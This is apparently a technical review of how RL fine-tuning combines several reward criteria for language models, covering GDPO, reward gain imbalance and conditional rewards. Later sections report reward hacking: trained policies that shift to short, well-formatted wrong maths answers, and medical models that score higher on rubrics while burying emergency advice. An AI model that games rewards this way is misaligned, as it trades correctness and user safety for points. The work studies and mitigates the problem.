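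Raising a weight also takes time. On a programming test, where programs had shrunk from 73 tokens to 19, COVER reduced the drop in the share of working programs from 0.141 to 0.090. But with or without COVER, news summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their coverage of the reference summary fell from about 0.24 to 0.05.

### Why the model matters

Two criteria can conflict in one model's answers and agree in another's. Imagine two models that each get half their answers to a problem right and keep half of them brief:

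| | Correct and brief | Correct but long | Wrong but brief | Wrong and long | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | −0.15 |
| Model 2 | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | +0.15 |

Both models can produce the ideal answer, but Model 1 rarely does. Most of its brief answers are wrong, so rewarding brevity in Model 1 mainly rewards wrong answers, while in Model 2 it mainly rewards correct ones.

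Lu and Jiang's explanation also depends on how often the model already produces the best answer. They ask when the combined score satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

½ × (steepness)² ≥ μ × (best possible score − current score)

Steepness is the size of the gradient, or how fast the score can rise as the parameters change. If μ is large and positive, the gradient can vanish only where the score is close to its best, so training can't stall far below it. If μ is small, training can stall at a poor solution that satisfies the easy criteria. The paper proves that μ is larger when the model gives the best answer a high probability, when that answer has a high combined score, and when the parameter changes favouring each of its successive tokens reinforce one another.

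This fits the difference between the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, but the paper doesn't test it, because some of the quantities in μ take too much computation to calculate for a language model. Even a large μ guarantees progress only on the combined score, so an individual criterion can still fall during training.

### Dents in the Pareto front

Fixed weights can also rule out a balanced action, even if training works perfectly. *AETDICE* (2026), a paper on non-linear rules for combining rewards, gives an example with three actions. One earns 9 on the first criterion and 1 on the second, another earns 1 and 9, and a balanced action earns 4 on both. With weights of w and 1 − w on the two criteria, the totals are 1 + 8w, 9 − 8w and 4. The larger of the first two totals is always at least 5, so the balanced action never wins.

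On a graph with one criterion on each axis, the balanced action lies below the straight line between the two extremes, in a dent in the Pareto front. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) explains that a weighted sum can reach only the parts of the front that bulge outward. A developer tuning the weights might not notice that the compromise exists, because moving w from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the result from one extreme to the other.

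Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who can send equipment to a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a poorer site with both. The owner may prefer the poorer site because it partly satisfies clients who want different minerals. If that site's yields fall in a dent in the trade-off curve, no fixed prices per kilo make it the best choice, so a weighted sum can't represent the owner's preference. Multiplying the two scores would select the balanced action in the *AETDICE* example, because that action scores 16 and each extreme scores 9.

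The usual reply is that a policy can choose actions at random. If it takes each extreme action half the time, it averages 5 on both criteria and beats the balanced action, so the front has no dent there once random policies are allowed. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states the general result that when policies may be random, the averages they can achieve form a shape without dents, and weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy.

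Language models normally choose their words at random, so the reply seems to apply to them. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) prove a version of it for a language model that takes the weights as an input. Weighted sums recover the whole front if the model can represent every probability distribution over answers and can reach the highest possible combined score for every set of weights. They call these assumptions easy to satisfy, but the experiments on interference suggest otherwise, at least for small models, because different algorithms left the same model at very different points, some clearly below the front.

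Ties are a problem even with perfect training. When w is 0.5, both extremes total 5, and so does every random mixture of them, so the weighted sum doesn't favor an even mixture over always choosing one extreme. Standard RLHF breaks the tie with its penalty for moving away from the starting model. For two answers with equal totals, the penalty keeps the ratio of their probabilities as it was before training, so the mixture comes from the starting model and may not match anyone's priorities.

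Like the earlier policy that alternated between lopsided answers, a mixture is a good compromise only if the averages matter more than the individual answers. If the product rule scores each outcome before averaging, the balanced action in the *AETDICE* example becomes the best choice. Hayes and colleagues note that scoring before or after averaging makes no difference for a weighted sum, so the order matters only when preferences are non-linear.

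*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a mixture that uses one policy 65% of the time and another 35% of the time, and beats a consistent policy on both average scores. The paper still warns that many tasks call for consistent behaviour. Roijers and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where choosing a patient's therapy by coin flip may be inappropriate.

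### The debate in multi-task learning

Researchers in multi-task learning, where one network learns several prediction tasks, have had a similar dispute. The simplest method adds up the errors on all the tasks and trains the network to reduce the total. Many specialized algorithms instead compute a separate gradient for each task and adjust the gradients to reduce conflicts between them.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared the plain sum with several of these algorithms. The tests included recognising overlapping digits, labelling 40 attributes of faces, interpreting street scenes and controlling a simulated robot on 10 or 50 tasks. No specialized algorithm consistently beat the plain sum once training with the sum included standard techniques against overfitting, such as stopping early. Earlier comparisons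 had often left these techniques out.

The plain sum also took much less computation, because it needs only one gradient calculation per step. On the face data, the PCGrad algorithm took about 35 times as long. With 50 robot tasks, the plain sum trained in about 15 hours, while three of the specialized algorithms needed more than a week. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialized algorithms had looked better partly because those algorithms themselves limit overfitting. They accept that the plain sum may do worse in settings they didn't test.

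Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, reach a less favourable conclusion from theory. They study linear networks in which all the tasks share one hidden layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do its best on every task at once. If it has fewer, the tasks trade off against each other. The possible results then form several curved surfaces, and balanced solutions can lie in the valleys where these surfaces meet, which no weighting of the tasks can reach.

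They checked this by predicting the forces in three robot arms, using a network with one hidden unit. They tried 100,000 random weightings of the three arms, and nearly all the solutions favoured one or two arms. Two specialized algorithms, including MGDA, found balanced solutions that none of the weighted sums had reached.

The two papers are compatible, partly because they measure different things. Kurin and colleagues mostly report averages across tasks, which suit a method that minimizes a sum, while Hu and colleagues look for balance between tasks. Hu and colleagues don't dispute that weighted sums work well in practice, and they call for a theory that explains why. Their proofs cover only linear networks at two extreme sizes, with one hidden unit or one fewer than the number of tasks. They also show that choosing at random between two trained networks removes the dents.

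Neither paper settles the question for language models, because multi-task networks give a separate output for each task. A larger network can label a face's hair colour and its expression equally well. But accuracy and brevity are judgments of the same answer, which can't be both long and short however large the model is. Extra capacity can still help a model find answers that are accurate and brief, which may be why the Qwen3 models did well. The specialized algorithms didn't reliably solve the problem in Lu and Jiang's experiments either. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, MGDA lost 0.42 from its peak accuracy, compared with 0.14 for the plain sum. But on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the case for the plain sum is weaker, because it was the only method that met the definition of interference.

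### Criteria that improve together

If every pair of criteria has a positive covariance, the covariance law implies that a small step on any positively weighted sum of the criteria raises all of them. Correctness and helpfulness, which nearly coincide in HelpSteer2, are likely to rise together in this way.

Criteria can also rise together under a simple sum when the task is easy enough. Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on the equal-weight sum of three rewards using GSM8K, which consists of school-level word problems. Accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.85 and clarity from 0.06 to 1.00. With the same model and rewards, accuracy had fallen sharply on the harder MATH-500 problems, so a test on one task can't rule out conflict between criteria.

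For *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) collected 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties and had native speakers rate them for fluency, tone, tone suited to the local culture, and accuracy about local facts. They then trained a language model to judge answers, either on all four criteria together or on one at a time. On the first three criteria, joint training worked about as well as separate training and required only one judge. On local facts, separate training helped slightly, but joint training made the judge worse. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest that a judge may need a search tool for this criterion.

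They next used a jointly trained judge as the reward model for another language model, leaving out the local facts criterion because the judge was unreliable on it. Automated judges rated the trained model higher than the original on all three remaining criteria. Human raters in ten languages preferred the trained model's answers in 56% of comparisons and the original's in 35%. The average human rating rose from 3.31 to 3.67 out of 5, less than half the gain in an automated judge's ratings for the same languages.

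This is good evidence that one model can learn several criteria together, but weaker evidence about how criteria conflict within a single answer. Each MENLO prompt belongs to one criterion, so training rewarded each answer on only one, such as fluency or tone. The evaluation also left out local facts, so the scores would not have shown whether a model that learned to sound more like a native speaker also got more local facts wrong.

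## Why the chosen weights are not the weights that operate

In the earlier example, giving accuracy and brevity equal weights lowered accuracy, partly because brevity scores varied more. A criterion's effective weight, meaning its actual influence on training, depends on the chosen weight but also on the spread of its scores and how sharply the judge separates answers that meet the criterion from answers that don't.

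### Weight times spread

In GRPO, only differences in reward between answers to the same prompt count. Suppose a developer gives format a weight of 10 and correctness a weight of 1, and every sampled answer to a prompt has the right format. Each total then includes the same 10 points for format, which cancel out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Correctness alone then determines the advantages, however large the weight on format.

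When the answers do differ on a criterion, its typical contribution to the differences in the total is:

effective weight in a plain sum = chosen weight × standard deviation of the scores

*CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four answers and three equally weighted rewards. The third reward has a standard deviation of about 3.8, compared with 0.4 for each of the others, and its variance alone accounts for 91% of the total reward's variance. To give all three rewards the same influence, a developer would have to cut the third one's weight to about a ninth of the others'. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on converting music into computer programs, warns that criteria with a large variance can dominate whatever weights the developer intended.

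By the covariance law, whether a criterion improves depends on both its effective weight and how its scores vary with those of the other criteria.

### How GDPO combines rewards

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, propose normalizing each criterion before adding. With a plain sum, GRPO adds first:

advantage = (total − average total) / standard deviation of totals

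GDPO adds last:

advantage on k = (score on k − average score on k) / standard deviation of scores on k

combined advantage = w₁ × advantage on 1 + … + wₖ × advantage on k

A last step normalizes the combined advantages across the whole batch of prompts, so that they don't grow as developers add criteria.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with two yes-or-no rewards and two answers per prompt. The table leaves out the batch step. The values are ±0.71 instead of the ±1 in earlier examples because this version of the standard deviation divides by one less than the number of answers.

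| Totals of the two answers | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |

When the totals are 0 and 2, the better answer meets two criteria that the other fails, so Liu and colleagues argue that the training signal should be stronger. GDPO doubles the signal, while GRPO gives the same signal in all three cases. Both methods rank the answers the same way, so in this example they differ only in that GDPO preserves the size of the difference.

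With more answers, the ranking can change too. Suppose one answer is correct but badly formatted, two are wrong but well formatted, and a fourth fails on both. The first three each total 1, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. GDPO gives the correct answer 0.63 and the two well-formatted ones 0.37 each, because correctness is rarer in this group.

*BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that GRPO can't distinguish score profiles with the same weighted total, whereas separate normalization generally can. One exception is a case Liu and colleagues mention, in which three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one criterion and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. They expect GDPO to give these answers non-zero advantages, but the two sets of normalized scores are exact opposites, so with equal weights they cancel, as they did for answers A and B in the first example.

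Within a single group of answers, GDPO is still a weighted sum. Each criterion's effective weight is its chosen weight divided by the standard deviation of its scores in the group, so it changes from prompt to prompt. If half of 16 answers meet a yes-or-no criterion, the standard deviation is about 0.5. If 15 meet it, the standard deviation is about 0.25, so meeting the criterion counts about twice as much.

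Dividing rewards by their standard deviation is risky when a small spread is mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, proves that this division makes updates noisier as the spread of rewards shrinks. The proof concerns a single reward, but GDPO divides this way for every criterion. In HelpSteer2, coherence scores varied little and raters agreed on them poorly. GDPO would give scores like these as much influence as correctness, even if most of their variation came from rating errors.

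### Tool calls and mathematics

Liu and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models to call external tools, such as a search function. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and another, 0 or 1, checked the format. They then trained three models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows the tool-calling results, averaged over five runs, and the results on AIME, a set of hard competition problems.

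| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calls, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
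| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the length limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beats GRPO on every measure in the table, but on AIME neither method makes a model more accurate than it was before training. GDPO shortens the answers there with less loss of accuracy than GRPO. Across all five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons and less accurate in four, and it produced fewer overlong answers in all 15.

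Some developers, including DeepSeek, have instead stopped dividing by the standard deviation. This separates totals of 0 and 1 from totals of 0 and 2. But when Liu and colleagues tried it on the 1.5-billion-parameter tool-calling model, accuracy was 29.3%, slightly below ordinary GRPO's, and the model never produced the correct format.

### When an easy criterion dominates

Staying under a length limit is easier to learn than solving competition problems. With equal weights on length and correctness, the 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps under both methods, while its correctness fell. Correctness later recovered more under GDPO.

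A modest cut to the weight on length can have little effect on how many answers run too long. Liu and colleagues tested lower weights on DeepSeek-R1-7B, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only when the weight fell to 0.25.

One reason may be that GRPO's normalization can remove the effect of a weight's size. When the model always gets a problem right or always gets it wrong, the sampled answers' scores differ only on length. GRPO divides the differences between total scores by their standard deviation, and the weight on length multiplies both, so it cancels out. A weight of 0.01 therefore produces exactly the same advantages as a weight of 1. GDPO applies the weight after normalizing, so the weight doesn't cancel, but length is still the only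 criterion with any influence on such problems.

The remedy that Liu and colleagues recommend is to pay the easy reward only when the answer also meets the hard criterion:

length reward = 1 if the answer is correct and within the limit, otherwise 0

With equal weights, a wrong answer now gets a total of 0, a correct but overlong answer gets 1, and a correct answer within the limit gets 2. The model no longer gets any reward for a short wrong answer, so length has no influence on a problem that it always gets wrong.

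With this conditional reward, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's 55.4% before training. Overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. GRPO's accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of its answers were overlong. The weights also became more useful for balancing accuracy and length, since lowering the weight on the conditional reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

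### Tests by other researchers

Several groups have since compared GDPO with their own alternatives:

- Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, multiply each criterion's chosen weight by its standard deviation within the group. This undoes GDPO's division, so answers to the same prompt rank exactly as they would under a plain sum. Only the size of the advantages differs, and it is smaller when the criteria conflict.
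- CorrGRPO also keeps the ranking of the plain sum. It divides by a number based on the correlations between criteria, so that a criterion with a large spread doesn't dominate the size of the update.
- Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, normalize each criterion as GDPO does but reduce its weight as its average score approaches the maximum. If length averages 0.98 out of 1 and correctness averages 0.5, their preferred setting makes the weight on correctness about 11 times the weight on length.

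The table gives average accuracy, or the share of programs that pass all tests for coding.

| Test | Before training | Plain sum | GDPO | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, mathematics, 4B model | 25.8% | 39.0% | 13.4% | 42.2% |
| Same, 8B model | 33.3% | 46.3% | 14.7% | 47.5% |
| Same paper, tool calls, 3B model | 36.1% | 51.0% | 52.7% | 56.7% |
| Same, 7B model | 47.8% | 58.4% | 60.1% | 63.0% |
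| Wang and colleagues, mathematics, 7B model | 47.8% | 33.2% | 42.6% | 49.9% |
| Hu and colleagues, coding, 3B model | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| Same, 7B model | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

Each method scores best in its own paper's comparison, so these figures are weak evidence about which method is best. The results also conflict, with DVAO scoring far above GDPO on mathematics in Jiang and colleagues' tests but below GDPO, at 40.0%, in Wang and colleagues' test. *SAW* (2026), which changes the weights as training progresses, reached 47.4% in that test.

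Separate normalization itself probably didn't cause GDPO's collapse on mathematics in Jiang and colleagues' tests. When they tested separate normalization without the step across the batch, it scored 38.8% and 45.4%, close to the plain sum. Liu and colleagues had found that the batch step made training more stable, so its effect may depend on the setup. The GDPO models stayed within the length limit at least 97.8% of the time, so they had learned the easy criterion at the expense of the hard one.

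Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, used GDPO without proposing a competing method. Their models answered questions about images and were about 2 percentage points more accurate on average when trained with GDPO than with GRPO. Rewards fell sharply near the end of most GRPO runs but stayed stable under GDPO. They suspect that separate normalization explains this but didn't isolate its effect from those of GDPO's other features.

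Verma (2026) reports less favourable results in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs. To train an agent that searches for information, Verma tried four versions of a home-made method that also normalized each criterion separately. None beat a single reward that gave credit for good search behaviour only when the answer was correct. Verma blames correlations between the criteria, but one version crashed and another ran out of memory, so the runs are weak evidence about GDPO. They are still consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that making one reward conditional on another can help more than adjusting weights.

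### Reward gain imbalance

The spread of scores depends partly on the answers and partly on the judge. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study the judge's part by asking a language model whether an answer meets a criterion. The score is the log probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". A confident judge might score a met criterion 15 and an unmet one −10, while an unsure judge might score them 2 and −1.

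A criterion's reward gain is the margin between these two levels:

reward gain = average score when the criterion is met − average score when it is not met

effective weight = chosen weight × reward gain

Here, a criterion's effective weight is how much meeting it adds to the expected reward. Suppose a rubric weights three criteria equally, but meeting them adds 5, 5 and 20 points. An answer that meets the first two should beat one that meets only the third, but it gets 10 points and the other gets 20.

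Fan and colleagues tested the natural remedy of rescaling each criterion so that answers that fail it average 0 and answers that meet it average 1. They used the true labels, which a developer wouldn't normally have. Rescaling still reduced exact ranking, the share of prompts for which the rewards put all the answers in the right order. On a dataset called PointRubric, exact ranking fell from 75.30% to 70.26% with the small model Mistral-7B as the judge, and from 84.89% to 79.14% with the stronger Qwen3.6-27B. On a second dataset, where a model had supplied the labels, it fell from 36.99% to 21.95%.

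To explain this, they split the difference between two answers' rewards into three parts:

difference = base signal + imbalance term + residual term

The base signal is what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain, so it always favours the answer that meets more criteria. The imbalance term compares the gains of the criteria that only one answer meets. In the example, after division by the number of criteria, the base signal is +3.3 for the first answer and the imbalance term is −6.7, which reverses the order. The residual term contains the judge's deviations from its own typical scores.

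Equalizing the gains removes the imbalance term, but it also divides each residual by the criterion's gain. If the judge is off by 4 points on every criterion, the error becomes 0.2 on the criterion with a gain of 20 and 0.8 on each criterion with a gain of 5. Together, two errors of 0.8 can outweigh a lead of one criterion. A small gain often means that the judge is unsure, so the unequal gains gave less weight to some of its least reliable scores. GDPO's division by the standard deviation can have a similar effect because it also enlarges scores that barely separate the answers.

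The imbalance still does harm in many cases. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, the raw scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the imbalance term favoured the better answer, but 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

### Limiting extreme scores

Fan and colleagues therefore propose to limit the imbalance without removing it. Their method, which needs no true labels, pools the judge's scores for all answers and criteria for each prompt and splits them into a low and a high cluster. It uses the median of each cluster as a limit and moves any score outside the limits to the nearer one. If the limits are −8 and 12, a score of 30 becomes 12 and a score of 5 stays the same. The method then averages the scores, using weights if the developer has set any.

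In the main comparison, clipping raised exact-ranking accuracy over the raw scores by 0.5 to 5.1 percentage points for both judges on both datasets. But on a separate PointRubric test set with equal weights and Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, clipping scored 81.0%, slightly below the raw scores' 81.6%. Most of the benefit comes from the upper limit, since clipping only high scores ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups correctly, compared with 1,007 for clipping both ends.

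The method helped more in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with GRPO and tested it on WritingBench, which is scored from 10 to 100. The model averaged 52.2 over three runs when trained on clipped scores and 45.8 when trained on raw scores, compared with 43.3 before training.

In another test, Fan and colleagues defined the correct ranking using PointRubric's published weights, which are 3 for "hard" criteria and 1 for "soft" ones. Even so, applying the same weights to the judge's scores did not reliably help. Across ten combinations of judge and scoring method, it improved exact ranking in four, made no difference in two and lowered it in four. Weights that a small network learned from labelled examples did better than equal weights in nine of the ten.

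### Still one number

Keeping the scores separate until late in the process lets a developer measure their spread and gains, and notice when a criterion with a small weight is dominating. But none of the corrections distinguishes intended imbalances from accidental ones. In the tool-calling experiments, correctness had a range of six points and format a range of one. If the designer chose those ranges to make correctness matter more, GDPO's normalization removes that priority unless the designer restores it through the weights.

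GDPO, its rivals and the clipping method still give each answer one number, so they repair scalarization without replacing it. They change how much clarity makes up for a loss of correctness, or cap the points one criterion can contribute, but strength on one criterion can still make up for weakness on another. The conditional reward also produces one number, but it doesn't let brevity make up for incorrectness, because a wrong answer earns nothing for being short.

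## When easy criteria make up for failure on essential ones

Letting a strong score on one criterion make up for a weak score on another is often harmless. If two answers are equally correct, greater clarity can reasonably make up for a little extra length. It becomes a problem when an answer can fail an essential criterion and still win on easier ones. Training makes this worse because the policy keeps moving toward whatever raises the total score.

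### The incentive to collect cheap points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of AI medical advice, explains the incentive using a rubric of pass-or-fail criteria. If the policy meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, its expected reward under a weighted sum is:

expected reward = (w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂ + … + wₖ × pₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Two criteria with the same weight therefore add the same reward, even if one is much harder to meet.

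Suppose a rubric for a question about a baby's fever has 20 equally weighted criteria, each worth 0.05. One requires the answer to say clearly when to seek emergency care. This takes clinical reasoning, and the policy does it half the time. Another requires a reminder to give fluids, which the policy includes 20% of the time but could easily include every time. Always including the reminder raises the expected reward by 0.04, while improving the emergency advice from 50% to 60% raises it by only 0.005. Even if the extra reminders cluttered the answers so much that the emergency advice was clear only 20% of the time, the policy would still gain 0.025.

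This shows what the reward favours, which may differ from what training produces. But points on easy criteria are also easier to reach in training, because GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that already appears in the sampled answers.

### Accuracy lost to format and length

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, recorded a policy making this kind of shift. They trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 10,000 mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, each from 0 to 1. The first was for a correct answer, the second for putting the reasoning and the answer in separate marked blocks, and the third for length, with full marks up to 2,800 tokens and none from 3,000.

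Between training steps 35 and 40, the average total score rose from 1.445 to 1.973 even though accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the combined score for format and length rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2. Short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn 2 out of 3 points, soon became the most common kind.

A correct answer in the right format and within the limit would earn 3 points, so the policy had not found the best solution. Yuan and colleagues explain that it got stuck because, once nearly all the sampled answers are short and wrong, few groups contain a correct answer for GRPO to reinforce.

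Their remedy is to change the weights during training. Each criterion gets a priority, which is the product of three factors:

- shortfall = softplus(5 × (average of all criteria − this criterion's average))
- volatility = 1 + this criterion's standard deviation / its average
- stagnation = softplus(−5 × this criterion's recent improvement)

The softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), is close to zero when x is very negative and close to x when x is large. The method rescales the priorities so that the weights average one.

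For example, suppose accuracy, format and length are pass-or-fail rewards whose averages are steady at 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95. The weight on accuracy becomes about 2.87, and the other two weights become about 0.07 each. A correct answer that fails on format and length then earns about 2.87, while a short, well-formatted wrong answer earns about 0.13.

The table gives average scores on three sets of competition problems. DRBO is an earlier method, and the version here raises the weights of criteria that are improving quickly.

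| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Fixed weights, accuracy counted double | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 | 80.05 |
| DRBO | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Adaptive weights gave the highest accuracy, but equal fixed weights gave a higher unweighted average across accuracy, format and length (75.35 compared with 66.75). The fixed weights are therefore worse only if accuracy matters more than format and length. Most people would agree that it does in mathematics, so equal weights don't reflect their priorities.

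The other rows provide a better argument against equal weights. Counting accuracy double and using DRBO both gave higher scores than equal weights on all three criteria, so no set of priorities could justify the equal-weight result. Part of the lost accuracy was therefore due to interference rather than a real trade-off. These are mostly single runs, so the exact differences may not repeat.

The size of the loss also depended on the algorithm and the model. With equal weights, accuracy was 37.53 under GRPO, 52.54 under GDPO and 54.34 under PPO, an older algorithm. When Yuan and colleagues trained a different model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, with GRPO and equal weights, accuracy rose from 8.49 to 15.87.

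They found a similar problem when models answered questions using retrieved documents. On a set of questions that call for long explanations, equal weights raised Llama-3.1-8B's citation score from 38.87 to 71.71 but lowered correctness from 21.67 to 14.83. In one example, the retrieved text gave the right answer, Rob Davies. The model cited the relevant document and fluently described the Department of Trade and Industry but never named him.

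Adaptive weights raised Qwen3-4B's average only from 78.92 to 79.50 when the rewards were ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Those three scores mostly rise together, so there were few cases to prevent in which a high score on one made up for a low score on another.

### Higher rubric scores and worse medical advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests compensation on medical questions, where rubrics are much longer. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on rubrics that typically contained 20 to 30 criteria. A judge checked each criterion, and the reward was the weighted sum of the results.

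The evaluation used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and reported two scores. Rubric coverage measures how well an answer meets the detailed criteria for its own conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness measures whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, based on a separate set of physician criteria held out from training. For example, an answer should state an emergency referral clearly and not bury it in other advice.

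On the 4B model, training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0 (the trained scores are averages over three runs). On the 8B model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. A developer who looked only at coverage would have concluded that training had worked.

One user in the test set wrote only "My baby has a fever." The trained 4B model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. One was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

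The fall doesn't depend entirely on the physician criteria. The researchers also had two language models compare pairs of answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

The researchers could also see the incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test raised it by 0.3, and deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. These last two effects are no larger than the judge's ordinary variation, since a paraphrase that kept the meaning changed the reward by 1.1 points. An answer could therefore score higher after losing its most important advice if it also gained a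 medical term.

### Testing other explanations

The trained model's answers were about four times as long as before, so length was an obvious suspect. The researchers tested this and several other explanations on the 4B model, without changing the wording of the criteria:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
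| Sum, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, with a mild penalty for drifting from the original model | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Sum, with a stronger penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

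Shortening the answers by 42% recovered only about one point of appropriateness, so length alone can't explain the fall, though the shortened answers, at 6,800 characters, were still long. Giving the critical criteria more weight also failed, even though the researchers set the weights of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero at the same time. That is strong evidence that adjusting the weights isn't enough.

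The stronger drift penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the model from learning. Coverage ended only 1.8 points above its starting value.

The training data didn't cause the problem either. The researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate answers released with the same rubrics, each the highest-scoring of six. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about the same as with the best reinforcement learning method in the study. Imitation avoided the problem entirely for medical advice, but it lowered the 8B model's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, by 12 points.

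Changing how the criteria were combined recovered part of the 28.1-point loss. Grouping them recovered 8.9 points, about a third, and scoring the list as a whole recovered 10.7, nearly 40%. Both changes also increased coverage, so the weighted sum was worse than either on both measures.

However, these two tests changed the judging task as well as the formula. For the grouped criteria, the judge read each group and returned one verdict, so it may also have read the answers differently. Multiplying the judge's original verdicts in code would isolate the effect of the formula.

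### Criteria that must hold together

The study's own method, ProRubric, divides a rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group:

group score = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

reward = (W₁ × group score 1 + … + W_K × group score K) / (W₁ + … + W_K)

Here q is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't. For a criterion that describes an error, q is 1 if the answer avoids the error. W is the total weight of the criteria in a group.

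Under this scoring, meeting an easy criterion adds very little reward if the answer is going to fail another criterion in the same group. If the criteria hold independently, the gain from improving one is proportional to the probability that all the others in its group hold. For example, if a group has three criteria and the policy meets two of them 90% of the time each, improving the third earns 81% of what it would earn if the other two always held. If the policy meets one of those two only 10% of the time, improving the third earns just 9%.

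In one training example, a user reports neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. ProRubric turns them into four groups:

- recognising the emergency (59)
- explaining possible causes (118)
- describing the expected tests (36)
- communicating clearly (20)

A language model rewrites each group as a short description ending with a failure clause, which states what would make an answer fail that group regardless of what else it contains. For instance, an answer fails the first group if it presents the situation as non-urgent. The judge then gives one verdict per group, so it does the multiplication implicitly when it applies the description, rather than code doing it explicitly.

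ProRubric reached 35.0 on coverage and 36.8 on appropriateness with the 4B model, compared with 32.1 and 26.0 for the weighted sum. With the 8B model, it reached 45.8 on appropriateness, compared with 29.5 for the weighted sum. The 4B model's reply about the baby's fever shrank to 5,277 characters and met both physician criteria.

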